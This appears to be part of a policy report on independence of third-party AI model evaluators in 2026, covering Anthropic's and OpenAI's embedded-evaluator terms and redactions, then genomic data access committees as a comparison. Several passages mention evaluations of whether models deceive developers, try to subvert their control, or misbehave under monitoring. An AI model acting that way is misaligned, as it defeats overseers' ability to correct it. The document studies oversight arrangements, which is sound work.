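The project was also slow. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* came out in July 2026, nearly six years after the election, and a company could retire several generations of AI models in that time.

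### How much applies to AI models

AI evaluators who hope to be invited back have a similar incentive to be lenient. Well-known evaluators also have reputations to protect, and Duflo and colleagues say that auditors in markets with only a few firms may have stronger reasons to do good work. But they add that recent American history suggests these reasons aren't enough without oversight.

The problem of unannounced changes applies even more directly to AI models, because a developer can alter a model or its filters on its own servers while an outsider is testing it. The outsider may see only that the answers have changed. Researchers need either a fixed version or a record of every change.

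Checking an evaluator's work is harder than checking a pollution reading. Gujarat had legal limits and standard methods, so a second team could go to the same chimney with the same equipment. Two evaluators testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon could reach different conclusions because they used different prompts, spent different amounts of time or disagreed about how much help counts as dangerous. If a regulator paid evaluators according to how closely they agreed, they might learn to copy each other's methods.

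A second evaluator could check a test with fixed questions and agreed scoring by rerunning a random 20% of it. Others can often check a report that a model did something dangerous by trying the same prompts. A report that nothing was found is the kind a lenient evaluator is most likely to produce, and it is much harder to check because that takes another thorough search.

Tests of retired models are easier to recheck than factory emissions, because emissions vary from day to day while stored weights stay the same. A second team could repeat a test years later under the same settings. It would still need access, which the developer might refuse, whereas the colleges in Gujarat were working on a scheme that the regulator supported.

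Random assignment worked in Gujarat because dozens of certified firms could do the same standard job. It could also work for a developer's safety evaluations if there were enough qualified evaluators. It suits outside researchers less well because they bring their own questions and expertise. It would make little sense, for example, to assign a linguist to test hacking ability. The experiment therefore supports having someone other than the developer hire and pay evaluators, but it didn't test how well a board would choose among researchers' proposals.

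## What happened when AI developers chose their own evaluators

AI developers were inviting outsiders to test their models well before 2026, and they usually decided how the results reached the public. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, that METR and Apollo Research had tested early versions of its o3 model. Apollo specializes in testing whether models deceive their developers. OpenAI said it reported outside testers' findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant".

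The terms were still strict when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI supplied a version without guardrails and let METR read the model's unedited reasoning. But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the public summary, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the summary.

Between July 21 and August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. They could read internal code and talk to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and that they used OpenAI devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted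 from it.

### Two pledges and an accord

In an essay published on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down and promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic. He said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reported. The same day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI soon added that they should have "editorial independence".

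On September 22, OpenAI published four areas for evaluators to test and seven principles for the work. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before the evaluator publishes them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. OpenAI also wanted both sides to agree on scope and access before testing began. These conditions are ordinary for an audit, but OpenAI was already describing something narrower than Altman had promised, because an employee doesn't negotiate a list of questions before reading internal documents.

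In late September President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. The signatories left open how the evaluations should work, so each company could choose its own evaluators and write its own terms.

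### Anthropic's first choice was a business partner

On September 18, Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators would observe models during training, speak directly to employees and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. The arrangement isn't exclusive, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

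Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group, under a partnership announced in December 2025 (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. A report that scared customers away from Anthropic's models could therefore cost Accenture money both as Anthropic's partner and as a seller of AI projects.

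On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter's minimum conditions were that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, that the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and that none of its payment should depend on what it finds. The letter also called for broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers had signed it by mid-October.

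Accenture seems to fail the second condition, unless a joint business group counts as insignificant. The third condition is harder to apply. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, which the letter's wording allows if the fee doesn't depend on the result. But an evaluator on a fixed fee may still want its contract renewed, like the factory auditors in Gujarat.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation organizations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including the evaluator's independence from the developer.

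By contrast, METR says it is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction. Its supporters include foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. It does accept a large amount of free model use from developers, which it uses for evaluations and for its own research and engineering.

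David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and other critics have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Because METR refuses developers' money, it can lose a developer's favor without losing its income. But refusing money doesn't remove the many friendships and shared opinions between evaluators and developers in a small field.

However, philanthropy may not be able to pay for many evaluators like METR. In August 2026, METR said in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Anthropic and Accenture together plan to spend at least $400 million a year. If most of the money for evaluation comes from the companies, most evaluators will probably depend on them.

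Anthropic itself says the funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that leading developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the founding members together and supply the first money. A pooled fund would stop an evaluator from depending on one client. But if the companies also controlled who received the money, evaluators would have to please all of them, which is why Kalkar and colleagues wanted a separate administrator.

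### October: who controls the report?

In October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said both companies still wanted strict editorial control as recently as October 5, three weeks after Amodei's essay. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals.

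The negotiators had also discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would protect secrets, but if it applied to whole organizations, it would also leave each evaluator dependent on a single developer.

Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately characterize all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. With new firms, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other.

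OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. But METR and Redwood didn't have the right to disclose this in the monitoring exercise, whose summary came out the following week. They said they expected more transparency in future.

Anthropic quickly improved its terms. On October 15 it announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but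 it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute these redactions without revealing what they cover. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the lowest tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards.

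Starting new evaluators at the lowest level makes sense, since a company can't know at first how well they protect secrets. But SecureBio now has to earn its promotion from Anthropic, the company whose report it is reviewing. Anthropic might reward a harsh review as a sign that SecureBio is good at its job, but the decision would still be Anthropic's.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The access is similar, but Anthropic chose METR, while a bank doesn't choose its government inspectors and can't ask them to leave.

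### November: OpenAI's four evaluators

OpenAI announced its own program on November 16, after signing agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for agreeing on scope, resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results, and provides for cooling-off periods. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the work partly as a way to keep its commitments under the White House accord.

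Each evaluator has a limited job:

- **Apollo** will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims about whether models try to subvert their developers' control, including whether training encouraged this and whether it has happened during internal use.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run. The two sides have tentatively agreed on another assessment but not on its scope.
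- **Transluce** will spend about six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. The two sides also intend to run a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027.
- **Goodfire** will analyze models' internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz approved of all four choices but wrote that Goodfire's role resembled contract work. He also relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. An evaluator willing to turn down that much money may be quite independent, but it is still awkward for OpenAI to appoint a company it recently wanted to buy.

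Mowshowitz regards checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments as the main purpose of an embedded evaluator, but nobody has that job. OpenAI picked METR as an evaluator. In October METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behavior, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive".

The evaluators also lacked employee-like access in other ways. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees at all (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). According to Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluator's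 team and selects which staff the team can interview.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. All of that may be true, but Anthropic had given METR much more access a month earlier, when there were no standards either.

| | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic | The four evaluators at OpenAI |
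|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the evaluator and its staff | Anthropic picked the firm | Anthropic picked METR | OpenAI, which in many cases also approves team members |
| Who pays | Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies free model use | METR's donors, for METR's part |
| What the evaluator sees | Access "comparable to an employee's" promised; details unsettled | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, except customer data, privileged material and model architecture | Models, records and approved staff relevant to an agreed question; no Slack |
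| Who may redact, and on what grounds | Anthropic may approve reports by firms new to it | Anthropic, within narrowly defined categories | OpenAI, for confidentiality; with Apollo, not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| May the evaluator say that something is missing? | Unsettled | Yes, and it may dispute the redaction | Apollo may, and may explain how this affects its conclusions |

The terms also differ among OpenAI's four evaluators. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information just because it looks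 bad, but Apollo would have trouble showing that OpenAI had broken this promise because only OpenAI knows what it has withheld.

### What an employee tells Apollo

Apollo accepted an unusual rule that it can't publish anything based on what OpenAI employees say unless it establishes the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls "attestation".

Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a team skipped a planned safety test to meet a deadline. Apollo can look for the test records, and if they show that the test was skipped, it can publish the finding, subject to OpenAI's redactions. If it can't find the records, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't publish the account.

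The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be wrong about other teams' work and an evaluator shouldn't publish office rumors as findings. But journalists and investigators usually deal with that risk by looking for a second source. Apollo may have no way to get one, because it sees only the records OpenAI has agreed to show it and talks mainly to people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

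The request for confirmation could also expose the engineer. If only five people knew about the skipped test, OpenAI's managers could make a good guess at who had mentioned it, and an employee who understood this might say nothing.

Employees had reason to be careful because OpenAI had recently fired three safety staff who had been closely involved with METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face incident. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. He takes no position on whether the firings were justified, but warns that they could discourage others from talking to evaluators.

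A company has to be able to discipline people who leak secrets, and outsiders can't tell whether these three did. Either way, their former colleagues may be wary of talking to evaluators unless OpenAI makes clear what staff can safely say.

All three saw the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled that outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access during Balesni's last week there. Balesni had asked colleagues why such talks were necessary when Altman had already publicly committed the company. The three have an obvious grievance against OpenAI, but their description of the terms matches what Apollo and OpenAI have published.

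### Did the chosen evaluators go easy on the companies?

The best evidence that developers didn't favor lenient evaluators comes from METR's work on Anthropic. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about the danger that AI could speed up AI research, and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). METR thought that a staff survey Anthropic had relied on provided little evidence about risk, because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately. Anthropic then gave METR more access for its next report, though it could have chosen a more lenient reviewer.

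METR then had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They conducted about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On November 5 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

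The same day, METR published a second review, of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and the company said the true figure could plausibly be higher but was more likely lower. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

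Nobody outside could have discovered this problem from the public report, because it lay in the difference between the two versions. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

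The finding that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast is a fairly weak test of METR's independence. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the finding would please some investors. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The finding that a safety document had understated the problem is a better test, because no company wants to hear that while investors are reading its disclosures.

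Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

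METR's main benchmark measure showed Anthropic's scores rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' were. Readers would need much of the underlying evidence to decide which explanation is better. Without it, they have to trust METR's judgment.

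McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about. The safety argument is serious, and it would apply even if Anthropic had no commercial interest in secrecy. But the safety and commercial reasons justify removing the same passages, and the company with the commercial interest decided which ones to remove.

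METR's experience suggests that deeper access can lead to heavier redaction. In its pilot with four developers in February and March, METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. By November METR was seeing much more of Anthropic's most valuable information, and the company removed most of the material METR considered best. The same problem could have arisen if an independent board had appointed METR. Someone who had seen the full text would also have to rule on disputed redactions, and none of the 2026 arrangements gives that job to an outsider.

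The November reports don't show how well Anthropic's newer terms work. Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information from those reports, and McCandlish said the project had begun well before the embedded program and was separate from it. The October agreement limits redactions to narrow categories. If those categories are narrow in practice and Anthropic keeps to them, METR's next report should contain much more of its evidence.

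The Hugging Face investigation gave the clearest sign that depending on a developer for access affects what evaluators write. OpenAI first offered METR and Redwood only two of the six days they eventually spent on site. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of their three visits, after they had pointed out gaps. Because they had so much material and so little time, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

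The two organizations then changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings. But they said the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting. Economists had to run an experiment to detect this kind of pressure among factory auditors, whereas METR and Redwood disclosed it themselves, which is to their credit and makes the pressure hard to dismiss. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

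Evaluators can also decline to give the company anything to quote. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo refused to provide a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But an evaluator that depends on fees might find it hard to refuse often.

Most of the public evidence about evaluators chosen by developers concerns METR. METR's list of updates includes six reviews of Anthropic's reports, models or systems between March and early November 2026, and two of OpenAI's. METR has its own money and a reputation to protect, and it is well known enough that a developer would attract attention by dropping it. Accenture, by contrast, has a large contract with Anthropic and a business to run with it, so METR's willingness to criticize Anthropic is weak evidence of what Accenture will do when it finds something Anthropic would rather not publish.

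There is also no public list of the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI considered and turned down. Such a list, with the reason for each rejection, would help show whether the companies avoided their toughest critics or lacked the capacity to work with more evaluators.

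## Committees that control genomic data, and whether they are independent

Geneticists have argued for nearly twenty years about who should decide which researchers get genomic data. When a project has sequenced thousands of people's DNA, a data access committee usually decides which other scientists may have the data. By July 2018 the committees of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had approved 42,292 requests, according to NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. Some committees are independent of the scientists who produced the data, but many consist of those scientists.

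### Why genomic data isn't open to everyone

The Human Genome Project put its sequence on the internet for anyone to use. Later projects sequenced many more people and combined their DNA with health and social records. In *Data Access Governance*, Shabani, Thorogood and Murtagh trace controlled access to the privacy concerns that followed. DNA carries sensitive information about a person and their relatives, and deleting the name doesn't fully hide whose it is. In *Better governance, better access*, Murtagh, Blell and colleagues (2018) note that researchers have shown how to identify an individual in a genetic dataset, but only if they already have a sample or sequence for comparison. Ordinary facts, such as a small home district combined with a rare disease, can identify someone more easily.

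The donors also agreed to particular uses. A consent form may allow research on only one disease or exclude commercial work. Organizers of studies that follow the same people for decades can't foresee every later use of the data, so they ask for broad consent and promise that somebody will check what researchers do with it. The committee exists partly to do that checking.

Some genomic data can be shared without a committee's approval. The International Cancer Genome Consortium (ICGC), for example, openly released data that was unlikely to identify anyone and kept the raw sequences under controlled access.

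### One request, from application to final report

Suppose a professor wants data from a study whose donors agreed only to research on heart disease, and NIH distributes it through its database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP). NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP* sets out what happens:

1. **Application.** The professor describes the planned research and names the people involved. Applicants must be permanent employees at roughly the level of a professor or senior researcher. Graduate students and postdoctoral fellows can't apply, but they can work on a project that an eligible person supervises.
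2. **Check by the employer.** An official at the university reviews the request and signs it too.
3. **Check against consent.** The committee responsible for that dataset compares the proposal with the limits on its use. A heart disease project would pass, and a diabetes project would not. The committee may also ask for more information if it thinks the research could stigmatize a group. It then approves the request, rejects it with a reason or returns it for revision.
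4. **Agreement.** The professor and the university have already signed terms of use as part of the application, and these now bind them. They must protect the data and report any violation within 24 hours of discovering it.
5. **Release.** The professor can use the data for one year.
6. **Later oversight.** At the end of the year the professor reports on the project, and either closes it or asks for a renewal.

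The most common reasons for rejection are a missing or inadequate ethics approval, a research plan that goes beyond what participants consented to, and clerical mistakes, such as applicants naming themselves as the university's signing official. None of these reasons has to do with whether the results might embarrass the scientists who collected the data.

The last step is the weakest. NIH had recorded only 38 violations by July 2018, or about 0.1% of approved requests, but that count includes only violations NIH found out about, and NIH relied on users and their employers to report themselves. Some of the violations weren't the users' fault. In one case that NIH (2018) describes, the scientist who submitted the data made the mistake, and NIH had 64 approved users destroy their copies and any analyses based on them. Shabani, Knoppers and Borry (2015), in *From the principles of genomic data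 sharing*, doubted that committees could oversee distant users effectively, partly because members may lack the expertise to judge another institution's security.

### Four bodies called committees

The European Genome-phenome Archive (EGA) stores data from many studies but leaves decisions about access to the scientists who deposited it. Each study or consortium sets up its own committee and chooses the members. When Shabani, Knoppers and Borry looked up 212 of these committees, most entries gave only the name of a contact person. An applicant couldn't tell who would judge the request or by what criteria. The decision might have been made by a committee or just by the scientist who ran the study.

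The archive has some influence over these committees. EGA's *Best Practices* asks them to answer first requests within two weeks, and warns that slow committees may get reminders from the archive and from journals, and could eventually have their dataset withdrawn. Withdrawal would matter much more to a scientist whose journal requires sharing than to one who never wanted to share the data.

Data producers can also let someone else decide who gets access. UK10K, a British sequencing project, let an existing committee at the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, handle outside requests for its data. According to *‘Pop-Up’ Governance*, the committee was experienced and had no stake in whether requests were approved.

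NIH's committees consist of government staff. NIH's *Data Access Committees (DACs) Charge and Roster* (2008) requires members to be senior federal employees with scientific, ethical or related expertise. The institute that convenes a committee may appoint them for a fixed term. Outside consultants can advise but not vote. The current members listed in the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases' *Data Access Committee* come from the institute's own offices and divisions. Those who produced the data generally take no part in the review, although a local committee leads it for some large studies.

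NIH's committees, rather than the scientists who collected the data, decide who gets access. The committees are independent of most of those scientists but not of NIH, which holds the data, pays for much of the research and employs scientists who apply for access themselves. The committees also have to follow government policy. In September 2025, NIH issued security standards for its repositories to comply with Executive Order 14117, which restricts certain foreign countries' access to Americans' sensitive data (NIH, 2025).

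Genomics England, a government-owned company, holds DNA and health records in the National Genomic Research Library. Its Access Review Committee independently decides on requests from academics, clinicians and companies, and monitors how they use the data afterwards. Members include people whose own data is in the library and specialists in fields such as clinical genomics and data security. Genomics England recruits the members, so the company that holds the data helps choose who decides on access to it. The committee has more discretion than NIH's committees because it considers whether a request is in the interest of the public and the participants.

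METADAC comes closest to an independent board. It began as a three-year pilot that handled the most sensitive data and the biological samples from five British studies, including one of people born in 1958. Murtagh, who chaired the committee, and her colleagues wrote in 2018 that it had members with scientific, legal, ethical and clinical expertise, plus two participants in longitudinal studies that METADAC didn't oversee. The five studies' lead scientists could attend as observers and explain their data, but they couldn't vote. Murtagh and her colleagues don't say who appointed the committee's members.

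| Committee | Who appoints the members | Do the data's producers sit on it? | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local committees at EGA | The study or consortium that deposited the data | Often, and sometimes nobody else does | Each committee sets its own |
| NIH | The institute that convenes the committee | Not usually | Limits on the data's use, and NIH policy |
| Genomics England | Genomics England recruits them | The published description gives them no seat | The library's rules, and the interest of the public and participants |
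| METADAC (2018) | Murtagh and colleagues don't say | As observers without a vote | Eight criteria, including consent, privacy and harm to the study |

### When producers decide who may use their data

Shabani, Dyke and colleagues (2015), in *Controlled Access under Review*, argue that scientists who produced data have a conflict of interest when they also control its later use. They may want to publish first, feel that the data belongs to them, or ask for co-authorship in return for access. Shabani and colleagues cite a survey of academic geneticists that found some withholding data even after publication, so the wish to publish first can't be the only motive. *A Double-Edged Sword*, which draws on interviews with 23 US academic geneticists, reports that the work involved in sharing is also one of the main problems.

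Suppose a laboratory has linked a gene to a disease, and a rival asks for the data to check the result. If the committee that controls the data is made up of people from the laboratory, they can ask for more detail, decide that the consent form doesn't cover the request, or take months to answer. Any of these might be justified, but the rival can't tell whether the committee is protecting the donors or the laboratory's own result, and the members may not be entirely sure either.

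Shabani and colleagues based their argument on how committees were set up, not on a count of good requests that data producers had refused for selfish reasons. Such a count would be hard to make because committees rarely published their criteria or the number of requests they refused.

It makes sense to involve data producers because they know what the data can and can't show, and donors may trust them more than a distant official. METADAC drew on their knowledge without giving them a vote, much as Yale's clinical trial project consults Johnson & Johnson and then makes its own decision.

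Murtagh and colleagues also think studies tend to be too cautious about their own data. One of METADAC's five studies, Understanding Society, restricted access from abroad. When its directors saw that the other studies did not, they were able to persuade their stakeholders that lifting the restriction was safe. A committee that worked for only one study might never have made the comparison.

If a committee keeps data producers as members, Shabani and colleagues suggest that a second, independent body supervise it and hear complaints, or an ombudsman if that isn't possible. They also want committees to keep a public log of approved and refused requests. Both ideas would suit an AI developer that insisted on making the first decision itself.

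Existing appeals processes vary in how independent they are. ICGC's *DACO Policies and Procedures* (2021) promised detailed reasons for every refusal and an answer to any appeal within 30 days. But the office that refused a request also reviewed the appeal, and could consult the consortium's management for advice. TwinsUK, a study of twins, instead used METADAC as its appeals committee.

### What committee members say about their work

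For two papers published in 2016, researchers interviewed 20 committee members and experts. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning they had set topics but let people answer at length. *Who should have access to genomic data* (Shabani, Thorogood and Borry, 2016) dealt with applicants' qualifications and how to hold them accountable. The other paper covered the purpose of the reviews.

Shabani's *Genomic data sharing* summarizes the second set of results, in which interviewees saw privacy breaches as possible but not imminent and could recall only a few cases of somebody re-identifying genomic data. They generally still considered controlled access necessary to maintain public trust. They were less sure whether they should judge politically or culturally sensitive research, such as work on ancestry, because they didn't see themselves as an ethics committee. A 2017 review, *Oversight of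 Genomic Data Sharing*, called for a clearer account of which uses of data are "objectionable". Without one, a committee has wide discretion to refuse a project it dislikes.

Interviewees also thought that oversight of approved users was limited, but they didn't want more of it because very few had seen a violation. This is weak reassurance, since committees are unlikely to find violations if they rarely check for them. Twenty interviews also can't show how common these views were, and rejected applicants might have described the committees differently.

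Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues surveyed committee members around the world between March and June 2022 for *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*. They recruited members through a volunteer working group and by searching for active, publicly funded genomic repositories. Thirty-five people completed the 15-minute questionnaire. About a third worked in North America and a third in Europe.

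Most had written procedures, but 71% said that committee work wasn't a formal part of their job. They described very different ways of reaching a decision:

- 37% said the full committee reviewed each request, 52% said a few members did, and 11% said one person did.
- 41% needed a unanimous decision and another 41% a majority vote. For 15%, the chair decided.
- 63% always or often consulted the original consent form, 25% rarely did and 12% never did.

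The last figure is surprising for committees whose main job is to respect consent, although some members may have worked from a summary of the permitted uses. The sample was small and overrepresented people interested enough in access reviews to join a working group about them, so the average committee may be less organized than those in the sample. Three of the four researchers led that working group, and Lawson manages software for reviewing requests, so they had reasons to favor the standard procedures and software they recommend.

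### Refusals, delays and inconsistent decisions

Some of the clearest approval figures come from a neighboring field, clinical trials. *Data sharing in clinical trials* reports on requests made between November 2012 and October 2016 for data from two large cancer screening trials. The US National Cancer Institute approved 199 of 215 requests for one trial (93%) and 214 of 240 for the other (89%). It turned down most of the rest because the data couldn't be used to answer the researchers' question.

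METADAC's applications and approvals both grew 2.5-fold over its first 24 months. Murtagh and colleagues plausibly credit METADAC with making the data easier to find and use, but demand for genomic data was rising in many places. Half of Lawson's respondents reported more requests over time, and almost none reported fewer. There is no comparison group of similar studies that kept their old committees, so the growth doesn't show that independence caused more approvals. This account also comes from METADAC itself. One of its authors observed 16 committee meetings and interviewed 18 insiders, but only 9 of the 31 applicants invited agreed to an interview.

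Delays are easier to document. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing*, a 2014 survey, included 80 people who had obtained data from dbGaP. For their first request, 37.5% needed less than three months to complete the application and receive the data, and another 37.5% needed three to four months. Lawson's survey covered only the committee's review. In it, 36% of respondents said the review took less than a week, but 27% said it took at least four weeks.

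Researchers who need data from several places are more likely to face a long wait. If each committee has a 27% chance of taking at least four weeks, and their response times are independent, a researcher who applies to four committees has about a 72% chance (1 − 0.73⁴) of waiting that long for at least one.

More recent papers give similar waits. *Integrating whole genome and transcriptome sequencing to characterize the genetic architecture* (November 2025) gives three to nine weeks for approval to use its US data. Generation Scotland, a large Scottish health study, normally takes up to six weeks, according to *Genome-wide analysis of 439 mass spectrometry-based proteomic profiles* (September 2026). Leaving the decision to the data's producer isn't necessarily much faster. EPIC-Potsdam, a German study, sends data requests to the scientist who runs it and promises a review within four weeks,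 according to *Population-based genome-wide association study of plasma complex lipid species* (May 2026). The Rhineland Study, which has a committee, promises the same.

Committees aren't always to blame for delays, since 71% of Lawson's respondents named incomplete applications as a common cause. But 29% said that members of their own committee interpreted the terms for sharing data differently. Separate committees probably disagree more often than members of the same one. Testing this would require sending identical requests to several committees and comparing their answers, which the survey didn't do.

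Slow reviews can also change which data researchers study. Lawson and colleagues cite interviews in which geneticists said they used private companies' data because it was easier to access, even though those datasets may include a less diverse range of people. An AI board that took months to review requests might similarly push researchers toward open-weight models or whatever a developer offered informally.

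### The Global Alliance's standards

The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), a nonprofit that develops standards for sharing genomic data, has tried to make committees more consistent. In 2021 it published its Data Access Committee Guiding Principles and Procedural Standards, which divide their criteria into "essential" and "desired". GA4GH says they cover written procedures, committees' terms of reference, how to handle requests and data leaks, and progress reports. A committee should check that applicants are qualified and that their plans fit the donors' consent. It can then approve the request, ask for clarification or reject it. GA4GH has since added model clauses for access agreements.

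It has also developed a standard vocabulary, the Data Use Ontology, that turns consent terms into categories software can read, such as "general research use" or use for a specific disease. If the dataset and the proposal carry matching labels, the committee has little left to interpret, and a data producer who wants to refuse a rival has fewer excuses. Many committee members are wary of letting software approve or reject some requests without human review. When Lawson and colleagues asked about this, 46% were interested but unsure how it would work, and 23% weren't interested.

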